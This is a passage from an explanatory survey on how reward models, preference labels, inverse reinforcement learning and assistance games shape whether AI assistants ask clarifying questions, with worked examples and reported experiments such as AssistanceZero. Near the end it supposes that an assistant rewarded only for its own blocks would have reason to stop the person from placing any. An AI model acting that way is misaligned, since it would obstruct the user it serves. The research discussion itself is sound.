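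If the share of raters with intent A is p, the Borda counts are p for guess A, 0.5 for the question and 1 − p for guess B. The reward model therefore scores guess A above the question once p exceeds 0.5, while an assistant that maximised the user's points would keep asking until p reached 93%. If a wrong deletion lost 20 points, or a thousand, that assistant would keep asking at even higher values of p, but the labels would stay the same.

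Labels of this kind can also teach an assistant to ask too much. Suppose a user wants a slide in blue and is equally likely to mean any of three shades, but little depends on which one the assistant picks. The right shade scores 10 points, a wrong one 8.9, and asking first 9. Each shade is wrong for two thirds of the raters, and they prefer the question to that shade by 0.1 points. The question therefore has the highest Borda count, although guessing scores about 9.3 on average, which is more than the 9 for asking.

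A synthetic experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues showed a similar pattern. The options were numbers from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number, while one above 0.8 had equal odds of being worth twice its number or nothing. Every option was worth its own number on average, so 1 was the best choice. Preference learning produced scores that closely followed the Borda count, which ranks the gambles above 0.8 lower than the safe options just below it. Preference learning favours whatever wins most comparisons, and has no general bias towards or against gambles.

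One of their examples is a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Labels from these users train the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority but greatly hurts the students who need the money.

The paper gives a condition under which preference learning ranks options by their average value. Roughly, hidden context must add the same kind of random variation to each option independently. Clarifying questions violate this condition. The question about the folder is worth 9 points whatever the user meant, while the value of guess A differs by 15 points between the two intents. A question is useful because it removes this variation, so the condition tends to fail where asking matters most.

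A better algorithm could not recover the averages from the same labels either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general, and the folder example shows why. Suppose asking lost the user 8 points instead of 1, so that a dialogue with a question was worth 2. Guess A, which averages 4, would then be the right choice. But a rater with intent A would still rank the options in the same order, since 10 is more than 2 and 2 is more than −5. An algorithm given only these rankings therefore cannot determine whether it should ask. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites work by Hollender and Kraiczy showing that a reweighted Bradley–Terry loss can make a reward model respect pairwise majorities. That would not help the user in the folder example, because guess A has a majority over both alternatives.

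### Judging finished dialogues

An obvious complaint about this exercise is that the raters saw a question but not what followed. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) consider the same choice, between answering a user directly and asking for more details. They argue that a rater can hardly tell which is better without seeing how the user reacts and how the chatbot's next reply changes as a result. Their method therefore uses preferences between whole conversations.

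Raters could instead compare finished dialogues. In one, the assistant asks, the user answers and the assistant deletes the right files, which is worth 9 points. In the other, it deletes the drafts at once, which is worth 10 or −5. The raters can now see everything that matters, but if they choose without error, 60% of them still pick the guess, because for them it scores 10 rather than 9. Shani and colleagues' main algorithm searches for a policy that people would prefer to any other, without fitting a reward model. Given these labels, that policy is guess A.

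The result also depends oddly on the penalty for asking. If there were no penalty, raters with intent A would be indifferent between the two dialogues. If half of them chose each, the dialogue with the question would win 70% of comparisons. With a penalty of a hundredth of a point, its share falls back to 40%.

Real raters make errors, and errors can help. Suppose they choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula applied to these points, so that small differences often confuse them and large ones almost never do. A rater with intent A then picks the question over the right guess about 27% of the time. A rater with intent B, who sees the assistant delete the wrong files, picks the question all but about one time in a million. Overall the question wins

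0.6 × 0.27 + 0.4 × 1 ≈ 0.56

of its comparisons with guess A. It also has the highest Borda count, at 0.63 against 0.52 for guess A, so a reward model fitted to these labels would teach the assistant to ask.

The reward model gets information about the size of the differences from how often raters make errors. More careful raters can therefore produce a worse assistant. Let s be the share of raters who mistakenly choose the question over the right guess. The Borda count of the question is (1 + s)/2 and that of guess A is (1.2 − 0.6s)/2, so the question scores higher only if s is above 12.5%. If the raters were twice as sensitive to differences in points, s would fall to about 12%, and the reward model would again prefer the guess by a narrow margin. The errors also have to be rarer when the difference in points is larger. Raters who make errors 10% of the time out of tiredness, whatever is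 at stake, choose guess A over the question in 58% of comparisons.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much value a developer can lose by relying on such labels. It defines *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best average value any policy could achieve to the average value a training method achieves. In the paper's model, users have different preferences and choose by the Bradley–Terry formula. Values lie between 0 and 1, and β measures how sharply choices respond to differences in value. If each user supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2 when β is large, even with unlimited users. The distortion of RLHF is at least about β. When training also keeps the assistant close to its original behaviour, as it usually does for language models, the distortion of RLHF grows exponentially with β or is unbounded.

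These are worst cases, and the folder example is much milder. On a scale from 0 to 1, guess A is worth 0.6 on average and the question 0.93, so an assistant trained to guess falls short by a factor of about 1.6. The loss comes from pooling people who want different things. Gölz and colleagues explain that if a developer could collect many comparisons from one person with fixed preferences, the Bradley–Terry fit would recover her values up to a constant.

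Numerical scores avoid this problem more directly. Suppose each rater scores a finished dialogue by how much it was worth to her, and the developer fits the reward model by least squares, so that it predicts the average score. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this recovers the average value even when the context is hidden. The question gets 9 and guess A gets 4, and guess A would score even lower if a wrong deletion lost more points. However, a few people with extreme preferences can dominate an average, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous. But to teach an AI when to ask, training needs to take into account outcomes that are very bad for a minority of users.

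### When the training becomes an assistance game

Reinforcement learning already averages over the situations an agent meets in training, which gives labels their best chance. The developer draws an intent θ at random and gives it to a real or simulated user, but not to the assistant. The two of them talk until the job is done. A reward model then scores the whole dialogue against θ, and the developer updates the assistant's policy π to raise the score. Over many dialogues, this training maximises

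J(π) = Σ over θ of P(θ) · E[ R(dialogue, θ) ], with the assistant following π and the user having intent θ

This is the same decision problem as an assistance game in which the designer has fixed the human model. In both, the assistant may use any policy that depends only on what it has seen. If the users behave alike, a given policy leads to the same dialogues with the same probabilities. If the scores also agree, the policy earns the same total on average, so the best policy in one problem is the best in the other. This holds whether R came from people's labels or from a formula, provided that it gives the right values.

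The objective doesn't mention any belief about the user, but the best policy acts as though it had one. To see this, group the dialogues by their transcript h:

J(π) = Σ over h of P(h | π) · Σ over θ of P(θ | h) · R(h, θ)

Each weight P(θ | h) is the probability of intent θ given everything the user has said, calculated with Bayes' rule. In a thousand training dialogues about the folder, roughly 600 users have intent A. An assistant that always guesses A scores 600 × 10 − 400 × 5 = 4,000 points, while one that always asks scores 9,000. Reinforcement learning will therefore shift the assistant towards asking, even though nobody labelled questions as good.

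Laidlaw and colleagues' objection that RLHF discourages clarifying questions is about training on single responses, which narrows the dispute considerably. For language models, they sketch a replacement in which one model plays a human with a task the assistant can't see, and another model, which can see the task, judges at the end whether the assistant completed it. A developer could reach nearly the same set-up from RLHF by lengthening the dialogues and showing the reward model what the user wanted.

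Several recent methods for training assistants to ask already have this form. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes clarification as a POMDP whose hidden state is the user's true intent. The assistant can think, ask or answer. A fixed simulator that knows the intent replies to its questions, and training compares the final answer with the correct one. The policy uses only the conversation history, without keeping an explicit belief about the intent, and receives an additional reward for each turn. *IntentRL* (2026) sets up the same kind of problem for assistants that do long research tasks. In *SWEET-RL* (2025), the *critic*, a network that evaluates each turn during training, has information that the acting model lacks.

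Rankings are still a problem when the reward model can see θ. Suppose it has learned only from error-free comparisons, which give the order of the three outcomes but not the distances between them. If it spaces them evenly, at 1, 0 and −1, then guess A averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the question gets 0, so the assistant again learns to guess. The question scores higher only if the distance from the question down to the wrong guess is more than 1.5 times the distance from the right guess down to the question. The true ratio is 14, so a reward model could be quite inaccurate about the distances and still teach the right behaviour, but it needs some source of information about them.

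A reward model fitted to numerical scores doesn't strictly need the intent θ as an input, because it learns each transcript's average score over intents, which is the average the objective takes. A reward model fitted to pairwise labels without θ again learns the Borda count instead.

### What the dialogues have to contain

The equivalence holds for the users and intents that the developer includes in training. If all, or even 95%, of the training users who ask for old material to be cleared out mean the drafts, the best policy is to delete the drafts. The mix of intents serves as the assistant's prior, and a developer who collects one correct answer for each request sets that prior without meaning to. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tests its assistant on CondAmbigQA, a dataset of 2,000 ambiguous questions.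 This dataset does better because it pairs each question with several things the person might have meant.

The training also needs a user who answers, and the assistant will learn to suit that user. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains one assistant with a patient simulated user, who answers a fixed number of rounds of questions, and another with an impatient one, whose limit the assistant doesn't know. The hypothesis is that the second assistant could learn to ask its most valuable questions first. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) gives the assistant the coefficients of its reward function, so it can learn to adjust its behaviour as they change. Both methods let an assistant learn something about when questions are welcome, which a fixed rule such as "ask about vague requests" would leave out.

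Users can also object after the assistant has acted. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that methods for fine-tuning language models to ask typically assume a fixed penalty for the user's effort, and some also end the conversation once the assistant commits to an answer. Suppose instead that the assistant can restore deleted files, and that having to correct it deducts 2 points. Making guess A straight away then averages 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2 points, slightly more than asking. An assistant whose training dialogues always ended at the first deletion would keep asking this user a question she would rather not answer.

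A simulated user may also differ from real people in ways that only show up later. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained assistants alongside artificial partners, who alone knew which of two kinds of object to collect. When human players replaced these partners, the assistants misread which kind the human wanted in 12% of games. In the rest, they coordinated as well as they had with their training partners. The assistants had learned from the shared objective to interpret one particular partner's behaviour, and people don't always behave the same way.

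Finally, the dialogue has to continue after the question. If training stops at the assistant's first message, the question has interrupted the user but has not yet helped with the task. Scored at that point, the question is worth −1 point and guess A is worth 4. Laidlaw and colleagues observe that RLHF for language models usually compares conversations that differ only in the assistant's last message. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) attributes language models' difficulty with planning long conversations and asking follow-up questions to this single-turn treatment.

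A label on a single message could still reflect what happens later if the rater accurately predicted the rest of the conversation, or if the developer let the conversation continue and labelled the message based on the outcome.

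## How a learned reward model differs from inverse reinforcement learning

Training on scored dialogues can lead to the same best policy as an assistance game, even when the scores come from people's labels. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is harder to classify, but it has more in common with reward models than with assistance games. Reward models and IRL could differ in the evidence they use, in how much of the reward that evidence determines, or in whether the system keeps learning while it acts.

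### Labels and demonstrations in one formula

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat almost anything a person does around a robot as a choice that reveals her reward function. To interpret a choice, the robot needs the set C of options she chose from. It also needs a *grounding* ψ, which translates each option into a trajectory, meaning a course of action the robot could take. The probability that she chooses option c is then

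P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ over c′ in C of exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

A higher β here means she picks the better option more reliably. If an option could stand for several trajectories, the formula uses their average reward.

For a preference label, C contains just the two behaviours she was shown, and ψ leaves them as they are. Dividing the top and bottom by the numerator gives

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · (r(b) − r(a))))

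which is the Bradley–Terry formula when β is 1. For a demonstration, C contains every trajectory she could have taken, so

P(demonstration | r) = exp(β · r(demonstration)) / Σ over all trajectories ξ of exp(β · r(ξ))

Bayesian IRL multiplies this likelihood by a prior over reward functions to get a belief about which one is correct. Many later IRL methods instead look for the reward function that makes the demonstrations most probable, and training a reward model does the same with labels. The main practical difference is the sum in the denominator. It has two terms for a label but usually far too many to add up for a demonstration, so IRL methods have to approximate it, for instance by sampling.

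Suppose the user with the messy folder clears it herself while the assistant watches. She can delete the drafts, delete everything from last year, or leave the folder alone. As before, the right deletion is worth 10 points to her, the wrong one −5 and doing nothing 0, and the assistant starts out 60% sure that she wants only the drafts deleted. If β is 0.2, someone who wants only the drafts deleted does that about 84% of the time, while someone who wants everything from last year deleted removes only the drafts about 4% of the time. Seeing her delete the drafts therefore makes the assistant 97% sure. If she instead labelled that deletion as better than the larger one, the assistant would also be 97% sure, but if she labelled it as better than doing nothing, the assistant would be only 83% sure. In this example, the alternatives she chose between matter more than whether she gave a label or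 a demonstration.

Jeon and colleagues apply the formula to several other kinds of evidence.

| What the person does | Options she chose from | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Switches the robot off | Off, or no intervention | Stopping where it is, or carrying on |
| Gives an instruction | The instructions she might have given | Any trajectory consistent with the words |
| Pushes the robot's arm | All the pushes she might have made | The robot's path, bent to fit the push |
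| Writes a reward function | The reward functions she might have written | What a robot would do if it optimised that function |
| Leaves a room in some state | The states it could be in | The past actions that could have led there |

When the human is choosing whether to switch the assistant off, the same model gives the noisily rational human from the off-switch game. Suppose the assistant has begun deleting drafts and the user stops it. With β still at 0.2, she would stop it about 12% of the time if the deletion were worth 10 to her and 73% of the time if it were worth −5. The assistant's confidence that she wanted the drafts deleted falls from 60% to about 20%. It can use what it learned on the next folder too.

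The formula also explains how a robot can infer some of what people leave unsaid. A robot that stands still complies with "Do not go into the water", but anyone who wanted it to stand still would have told it to. The robot can infer this by considering what other instructions the person might have given, but not by only checking its actions against the person's words. On TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, Rohin Shah gave an example of inferring what people want from the state of a room. Vases break easily and cannot be put back together, yet most vases are whole, so somebody probably wants them that way. A robot can work this out without seeing anyone touch a vase, if it knows how vases behave.

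NeurIPS reviewers of *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) decided that its framework improved understanding of how the methods compare, though they had at first suspected it was a literature review with an interesting theory attached. They singled out its treatment of *meta-choice*, which applies the formula to the person's choice of how to give feedback. For example, a user who uses the off switch when she could have typed a correction gives the assistant information through that choice.

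The framework works less well when the robot has to guess what the user's options were. A preference label comes with the exact options she saw, but a demonstration doesn't, so the robot assumes she considered every alternative. If she deletes last year's files because she has never heard of the archive, an assistant that makes this assumption will conclude that she rejected the archive and wants the files gone for good.

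A preference label can also lack information that a demonstration provides. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot crossing a room, with a reward that adds up three weighted features: avoiding the rug, avoiding dirt, and reaching a goal. If a person compares two routes that both reach the goal, the goal feature adds the same amount to both scores, so the label carries no information about the goal's weight. A demonstration does carry that information, because the person chose it over many routes that never reach the goal.

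### What the evidence leaves undecided

Leike and colleagues objected that behaviour alone does not determine the reward. Carroll (2018), in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, reported that this is true in most settings, even when the demonstrator is close to optimal. Methods for selecting one reward function seem to work reasonably well in simple environments. Carroll was unsure whether learning from preferences did any better.

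Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ to

r′(s, s′) = r(s, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the starting state (assuming that Φ is bounded and the task goes on indefinitely). Every plan's total changes by the same amount, so r and r′ have the same best plan, and an optimal demonstration is not evidence for one over the other. Labels on short clips sometimes do distinguish them, because clips that end in different states gain different amounts from Φ.

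Other cases do matter. Suppose that in every folder the assistant has seen so far, the old files were drafts and the recent ones were signed contracts, and the user always wanted the old drafts deleted. Two reward functions fit:

- r₁ gives 1 point for each old file deleted and −1 for each recent one.
- r₂ gives 1 point for each draft deleted and −1 for each contract.

In those folders the two functions give every possible action the same total. They therefore assign the same probability to any demonstration, any label and any use of the off switch, so more evidence from such folders would never favour either function. Then the assistant finds a signed contract from last year, which it should delete under r₁ but keep under r₂.

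An assistant that considered both functions equally likely would value deleting the contract at 0 on average. If asking a question took off 0.1 points, asking would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the assistant would ask. A method that had settled on r₁ would delete the contract. A method that had settled on an even blend of the two would score the deletion at 0, the same score it would give to deleting something the user was known not to care about. Doubt and indifference therefore look the same when reduced to a single number, whether the reward was inferred by IRL or fitted to labels.

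The scale of the reward is uncertain too. In the formula for choices, r always appears multiplied by β, so a person with β = 1 and rewards of 10 and −5 behaves the same as someone with β = 10 and rewards of 1 and −0.5. The scale doesn't change which deletion is best, but it can change whether the assistant should ask. Her answer about the folder is worth 6 points with the larger rewards and 0.6 with the smaller ones. If a developer has set the penalty for interrupting her at 1 point by hand, the assistant asks in the first case and guesses in the second.

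Inferring a reward is harder if the learner also has to work out how rational people are. Reversing the signs of both the rationality parameter β and the reward r leaves their product unchanged, so a person who reliably picks what is best for her makes the same choices as a person with the opposite goals who reliably picks what is worst for her. Someone who doesn't care about anything and acts out of habit could also make those choices. As Carroll explains, nobody can learn both the reward and the person's way of planning from demonstrations without further assumptions, because some absurd combination of the two always explains the data perfectly. Developers rule out the reversed person by assuming that β is positive. They make the same assumption when they fit a reward model, so preference labels don't avoid the problem.

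Shah gives a less absurd example in his interview. Rich countries put great effort into feeding their own citizens and much less into feeding people elsewhere. A robot that assumed people were roughly rational would conclude that they care slightly about hunger abroad. Shah thinks this may not be what anyone wanted the robot to learn, though in some sense it accurately reflects what the countries do. A robot that assumed people were failing to live up to their values could instead infer that they care more than their aid budgets suggest.

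Comparisons have an advantage over demonstrations for teaching caution, because a cautious assistant needs to know how bad a mistake would be, and competent people rarely make the mistake in front of it. At β = 1, a user who means to delete only the drafts would delete everything by accident about once in 3.3 million attempts if that lost her 5 points. If it lost her 20, she would do so even less often, and no realistic collection of demonstrations would show the difference. But a developer can ask her to compare two bad outcomes. Suppose redoing a day's work is worth −12 to her. She would rather lose the files if that loses her 5 points, and rather redo the work if losing the files loses her 20, so one label separates the two cases. The rankings of replies that failed to teach asking did not include a reference outcome like the day's work.

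### Learning first and acting afterwards

The difference that matters most for asking is timing. Shah and colleagues wrote about it in 2020 in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, which aimed to explain why the models proposed by Fern and colleagues and in the CIRL paper were useful. Shah explained the paper on TalkRL.

It compares two ways for an AI system to help someone. In *reward learning*, one module interacts with the person to learn what she wants and forms a belief b over the hidden parameter θ. It passes b to a second module, which maximises the expected reward under b. The second module cannot ask questions, and its observations do not change b. In *assistance*, a single agent does both jobs, as in an assistance game with a fixed human model, and learning about θ is useful only because it improves the agent's later actions.

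The paper also proves that reward learning is equivalent to a restricted assistance problem, in which all the learning has to happen in an opening phase and the players can only communicate during that phase. Shah calls this "two-phase communicative assistance". Without the restrictions, an agent can still learn first and act afterwards, but it can also choose other plans, so its best plan is at least as good.

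Inverse reinforcement learning counts as reward learning because the person demonstrates the task in one episode and the robot does it without her in a later one. Shah adds that a robot still unsure of the reward by then could maximise the worst-case or fifth-percentile reward. That would be a form of caution, but the robot still couldn't ask questions.

In *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Lawrence Chan recalls that this two-step arrangement was a common naive picture of how alignment might go before large language models. A developer would run IRL on a large record of human behaviour, such as the internet, to recover a reward function for human values, then train an AI to maximise it. RLHF kept the two steps but replaced the record of behaviour with preference labels.

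Shah gives three examples of behaviour that the restriction rules out. In one, Alice wants a pie, but the robot doesn't know whether she would like apple, blueberry or cherry, and it can't reach her at the office. The crust is the same for all three, so an assistive robot makes it first and asks which filling she wants when she gets home. If the crust takes an hour, the filling and baking take another, and Alice will be home in an hour, the right pie is ready in two hours. A reward learner could wait for her before starting, which takes three hours, or guess, with a one in three chance of being right. It can't plan to make the crust first and ask later, because it finishes learning before it starts making anything.

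In another example, a new household robot starts with a sensible question, asking its owner when she likes to eat dinner. It then asks what colour she would paint the house and where she would prefer to hide if aliens came from Mars. Every answer gives it some information about her reward function. A reward learner can choose its own questions, but it chooses them to learn about θ, and it needs information from the other module about which situations are likely to arise. The assistive robot doesn't ask about aliens until there is some sign of them.

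If the owner is equally likely to prefer blue or green paint, asking her which she prefers provides one bit of information about θ, but her answer is worth nothing if nobody is going to paint the house. The question about the messy folder provides slightly less information, about 0.97 bits, but is worth 6 points. A robot that chose questions only for the information they provide would therefore ask about the paint.

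Ananthakrishnan and colleagues build this priority into their measure of success, *assistance regret*, which compares the total reward that the human and assistant earn over many rounds with what the best pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. Not knowing preferences that never come up doesn't increase an assistant's regret. They also allow the human's preferences to change between rounds, so a reward function inferred at the start could gradually go out of date.

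In Shah's remaining example, a kitchen robot helps without asking questions. It starts with an obvious job, loading the dirty dishes. When the human starts collecting ingredients for a pie, the robot gets out the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A reward learner could watch her bake from start to finish and help the next time. The assistive robot helps with the pie she is making now, provided it has enough information about baking and what people tend to want to predict with confidence that the bowl will be useful. It also does a different task from hers. Laidlaw and colleagues criticise autocomplete assistants such as Copilot on this point, arguing that an assistant's actions should complement the user's rather than just predict or replace them.

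These examples show what an optimal agent would do. Shah acknowledges that the paper's method is to write down the mathematics and check whether its best solution is what people want, without considering how to build it. The case for assistance is convincing as a claim about optimal behaviour, though a designer who anticipated the pie problem could program the robot to start with the crust.

Shah and his colleagues argue that alternating between reward learning and acting, such as ten steps of each, doesn't provide the same benefits. They call this *interactive reward learning*. The two modules still work separately, so the acting module treats its current belief as final. In the folder example, it would delete the drafts even if the next round of questions was about to begin. An assistive agent would wait because it expects to learn more.

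The assistive agent needs a lot of computation because it has to keep a belief over everything the person might want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) avoids this by not inferring what she wants. Its assistant tries to increase her *empowerment*, roughly the influence her actions have over what happens. The method beat earlier ones on synthetic benchmarks and could handle Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. An assistant like this would presumably be reluctant to delete contracts, since that takes options away from her, so this kind of caution may not require any belief about what she wants. But the assistant would have no obvious reason to ask which files she meant.

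### Whether reward models have to work this way

Shah distinguishes how developers train a system from how the system behaves after training. The two paradigms describe that behaviour. He says on TalkRL that developers can use human feedback to train a system that behaves in either way.

The scored dialogues with a hidden intent show that an assistant can learn during a conversation even though its reward model was fixed before it had any real users. Developers can change the two practices that separate reward modelling from this kind of learning, which are training on single responses and giving the reward model no access to the user's intent.

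Collecting labels during training doesn't by itself remove the separation. Christiano and colleagues' reward model kept improving while their agent learned, but the agent never put off an irreversible action to wait for a label. In this respect their method resembles the alternating scheme.

*Active* preference learning also chooses which comparisons to show people. Jeon and colleagues trace it from early methods that selected queries using the formula for noisy choices, through methods that constructed new queries from scratch, to neural-network reward models. It can resolve ambiguities that passive collection would leave in place. If r₁ and r₂ are equally likely, comparing two ways of clearing one of the familiar folders gives no information about which function is right, but a single comparison between keeping and deleting an old contract distinguishes them. However, the training procedure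 will only generate a case with an old contract in the folder if it still treats r₂ as possible, so a network that has settled on r₁ will not produce that comparison.

Even well-chosen queries only make the deployed assistant less likely to need an answer, and give it no way to request one.

A developer could also apply IRL to a language model's training data. The developer would treat each answer a person wrote to a prompt as a choice from all the answers that person might have written, then look for a reward function under which the written answers score well. That function would score responses to prompts, so it would effectively be a reward model. Training an assistant on it one response at a time would cause the same problems as before.

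It also matters whose behaviour the method learns from. A user clearing her own folder never asks which files she means, so her demonstrations contain no questions, but a human assistant clearing it for her does ask. Standard IRL assumes that the demonstrator knows the reward, so it can explain the assistant's question only by treating asking as rewarding in itself. An agent trained on the inferred reward might keep asking after being told the answer. Explaining the question as an attempt to find something out would require modelling the human assistant as unsure what the user wanted, which means treating the demonstration as one side of an assistance game.

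A user's answer to an assistant's question can itself be a preference label. An assistant that is unsure about the folder could show the user the result of each deletion and ask which she prefers. With β = 1 and the usual points, she would almost never pick the wrong folder, so one label is enough.

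## Experiments with agents that optimise for an unknown goal

Most arguments for assistance games concern optimal agents, but several groups have since built agents that approximate them. Some trained a network on the shared reward to see whether the predicted behaviour appeared. Another group left a language model unchanged and wrote a program that makes it estimate, before each reply, how useful the answer to a question would be.

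### Learning from a partner who knows the task

Woodward and colleagues ran their object-collecting games on a small grid, usually five cells by five with ten objects. Only the artificial partner knows which of the two kinds of object to collect, and neither player can send a message, since the only actions are moving one cell and staying put. The researchers gave out rewards and updated the networks only after a game ended. During a game, the assistant can therefore learn what to collect only from its partner's actions.

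The trained pair earned an average of 4.6 points a game, compared with 4.0 for the partner alone and 4.9 when the assistant was given the target from the start. When the researchers deducted 0.4 points for each of the partner's moves, the partner alone earned 1.2 points and the pair earned 3.6, of which the assistant collected 3.2. Presumably the partner moved just enough to reveal the target and left the rest to the assistant. An assistant whose network had no memory of earlier moves raised the score only to 2.0.

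In some versions, each agent could see only the neighbouring cells. Across the series, the paper reports that assistants learned to seek information and ask questions through their movements. The reward had no term for asking questions, so this is a small but direct demonstration of asking that follows from the objective. It involved only two possible goals and a partner that was learning at the same time and could adapt to the assistant.

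### A building game with more than 10^400 goals

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted goals closer to the ones people really have. In their game, a person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. The building space has 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten kinds of block (counting air). Only the person sees the finished house, which appears as a transparent blueprint. Both players gain 1 point for a block that brings the structure one step closer to the blueprint and lose 1 point for a block that takes it a step further away. The houses come from an earlier study whose participants could build whatever they liked, and the researchers kept some of the houses back for testing.

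The assistant can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. It cannot send messages, so it cannot ask questions. It can learn by watching the person, and it could also learn by placing a block to see whether the person breaks it. The paper's measures count correct blocks and human actions, so they don't distinguish a block placed as a test from one placed to help.

The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes an action more likely when better-than-expected reward follows it. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint, but it learned to do almost nothing when the blueprint was hidden. A right block gains one point and a wrong block loses one, so placing a block that has probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 points on average, which is positive only if p is above one half. An untrained assistant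 has thousands of possible placements and is nearly always wrong, so the clearest signal early in training is that building loses points. The reward is also noisy, because it is shared and depends on the person's actions too, and because even a sensible guess about a hidden house is sometimes wrong. PPO learned to leave the blocks alone before it had learned to predict which ones were right.

The theory predicts caution that comes from doubt about the goal, and this caution should lessen as the person's work reveals the house. The PPO assistant's inaction doesn't fit that prediction, since it contributed nothing over whole games, including the late stages, when half-built walls would have shown much of the plan. The result also qualifies the argument that reinforcement learning on correctly scored tasks will shift an assistant towards the best policy, because the scores here came straight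 from the true goal and a standard algorithm still didn't find a good policy.

The assistant built about 7% of the house when it was rewarded only for its own blocks and given extra training towards correct placements. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that an assistant trained this way is no longer solving the assistance game, and that the change could be dangerous. An assistant that earns points only for its own blocks has a reason to stop the person from placing any.

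### Separating prediction from action

AssistanceZero, the algorithm that worked, extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by searching through possible continuations. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules of the game. The building assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or how many points a block will earn, so it has to predict both. Its network reads the history of the game and has four outputs, or *heads*:

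- the policy head rates the assistant's possible actions
- the value head estimates the total reward still to come
- the goal head gives, for each cell, a probability for each kind of block
- the human-action head predicts what the person will do next

To choose a move, the program tries an action in imagination, draws a human reply from the fourth head and scores the result with an average over possible houses:

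R̂ = Σ over θ of p(θ | history) · R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

If the goal head gives a cell a 70% chance of being planks, placing planks there has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. The program follows a sequence of actions until it reaches a position it has not examined, then adds the value head's estimate of that position to the running averages for those actions. After many repetitions, it favours the actions it has explored most. Training then adjusts the policy head to match the search, the goal head to match the real blueprint, and the human-action head to match what the person did.

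The results below come from 1,000 games on unfamiliar houses, with a simulated person.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best variant of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did equally well when tested without search, using only its policy head, so search seems to matter mainly during training. Without memory, the assistant's contribution fell to about zero, as expected if it has to work out the house gradually from the person's actions. PPO still did poorly with an added goal-prediction task, which suggests that predictions help only when part of the system plans with them. The designers made the network output a belief about the goal, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network trained on the objective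 alone would learn to maintain such a belief.

### Choosing a model of the person

Training takes far more games than people could play, so a human model stands in for the person. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight such models. Two maximise reward with the blueprint in view, and one of these approximates the noisily rational human of the off-switch game. Three imitate recordings of five people building houses over 18 sessions. In half the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped but couldn't see the blueprint or talk to them. The remaining three use a method called piKL, which adds search to an imitator so that it pursues the goal but stays close to how people move.

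Both reward maximisers built much too fast to resemble real people, and they predicted people's next actions poorly. The one trained with PPO had completed 79% of the house after three minutes, when people had completed 25%. The imitators predicted actions well, but their small errors accumulated. After ten minutes, the imitator trained on all the recordings had completed 41% of the house, compared with 80% for people. The piKL model built from the same recordings predicted actions almost as well as that imitator and had completed 75% in the same time.

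The researchers then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others. The piKL models produced the best assistants and the reward maximisers the worst. Much of the theory of assistance games assumes a noisily rational human, and this result is evidence against applying that assumption directly in practice. Leike and colleagues had objected that nobody can prescribe how a user will behave, but here 18 recorded sessions were enough for a usable approximation, although people in this game can only move around and place or break blocks.

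### Better than imitation, with no test against labels

Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant with two others, whose training resembles the first stages of training a language model. The first is a network trained to predict a human model's moves in 10,000 games without seeing the blueprints. It behaves much like autocomplete, acting when it is confident of the person's next move. The second is the same network after *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which here trained it to imitate the experienced player who had helped in the recordings.

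When the best human model played the person, the assistant trained on the assistance game built 26% of the house, and the SFT assistant built 2.9%. The person needed 245 building actions alone, 241 with the SFT assistant, and 179 with the assistant trained on the assistance game.

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the SFT assistant, with AssistanceZero's assistant and with an expert human player. Nobody told them which assistant they had. They rated the SFT assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero's assistant than alone. AssistanceZero's assistant showed several behaviours that nobody had programmed. After watching a person outline the foundations, it dug them out. When it had built some walls too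 high and the person broke one of the excess blocks, it broke the rest. Participants singled out this response to correction for praise.

The SFT assistant had nine sessions of expert help to imitate, whereas AssistanceZero practised at length in a simulator that scored every block against the true blueprint. Some of the gap between them may therefore come from practice with exact scores. Mistakes in this game are also easy to undo, since a wrong block loses a point and breaking it earns the point back. The results are weak evidence about caution because the assistant never had to decide whether to risk something irreversible.

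There was also no RLHF baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that developers usually set up RLHF for a single agent. They also say that RLHF usually compares single responses, which here would mean asking people whether a step to the left was better than a step up. More than half of the assistant's actions are movements, and it is hard to see how anyone could judge them one at a time. Laidlaw and colleagues add that for language models, SFT alone often performs almost as well as RLHF.

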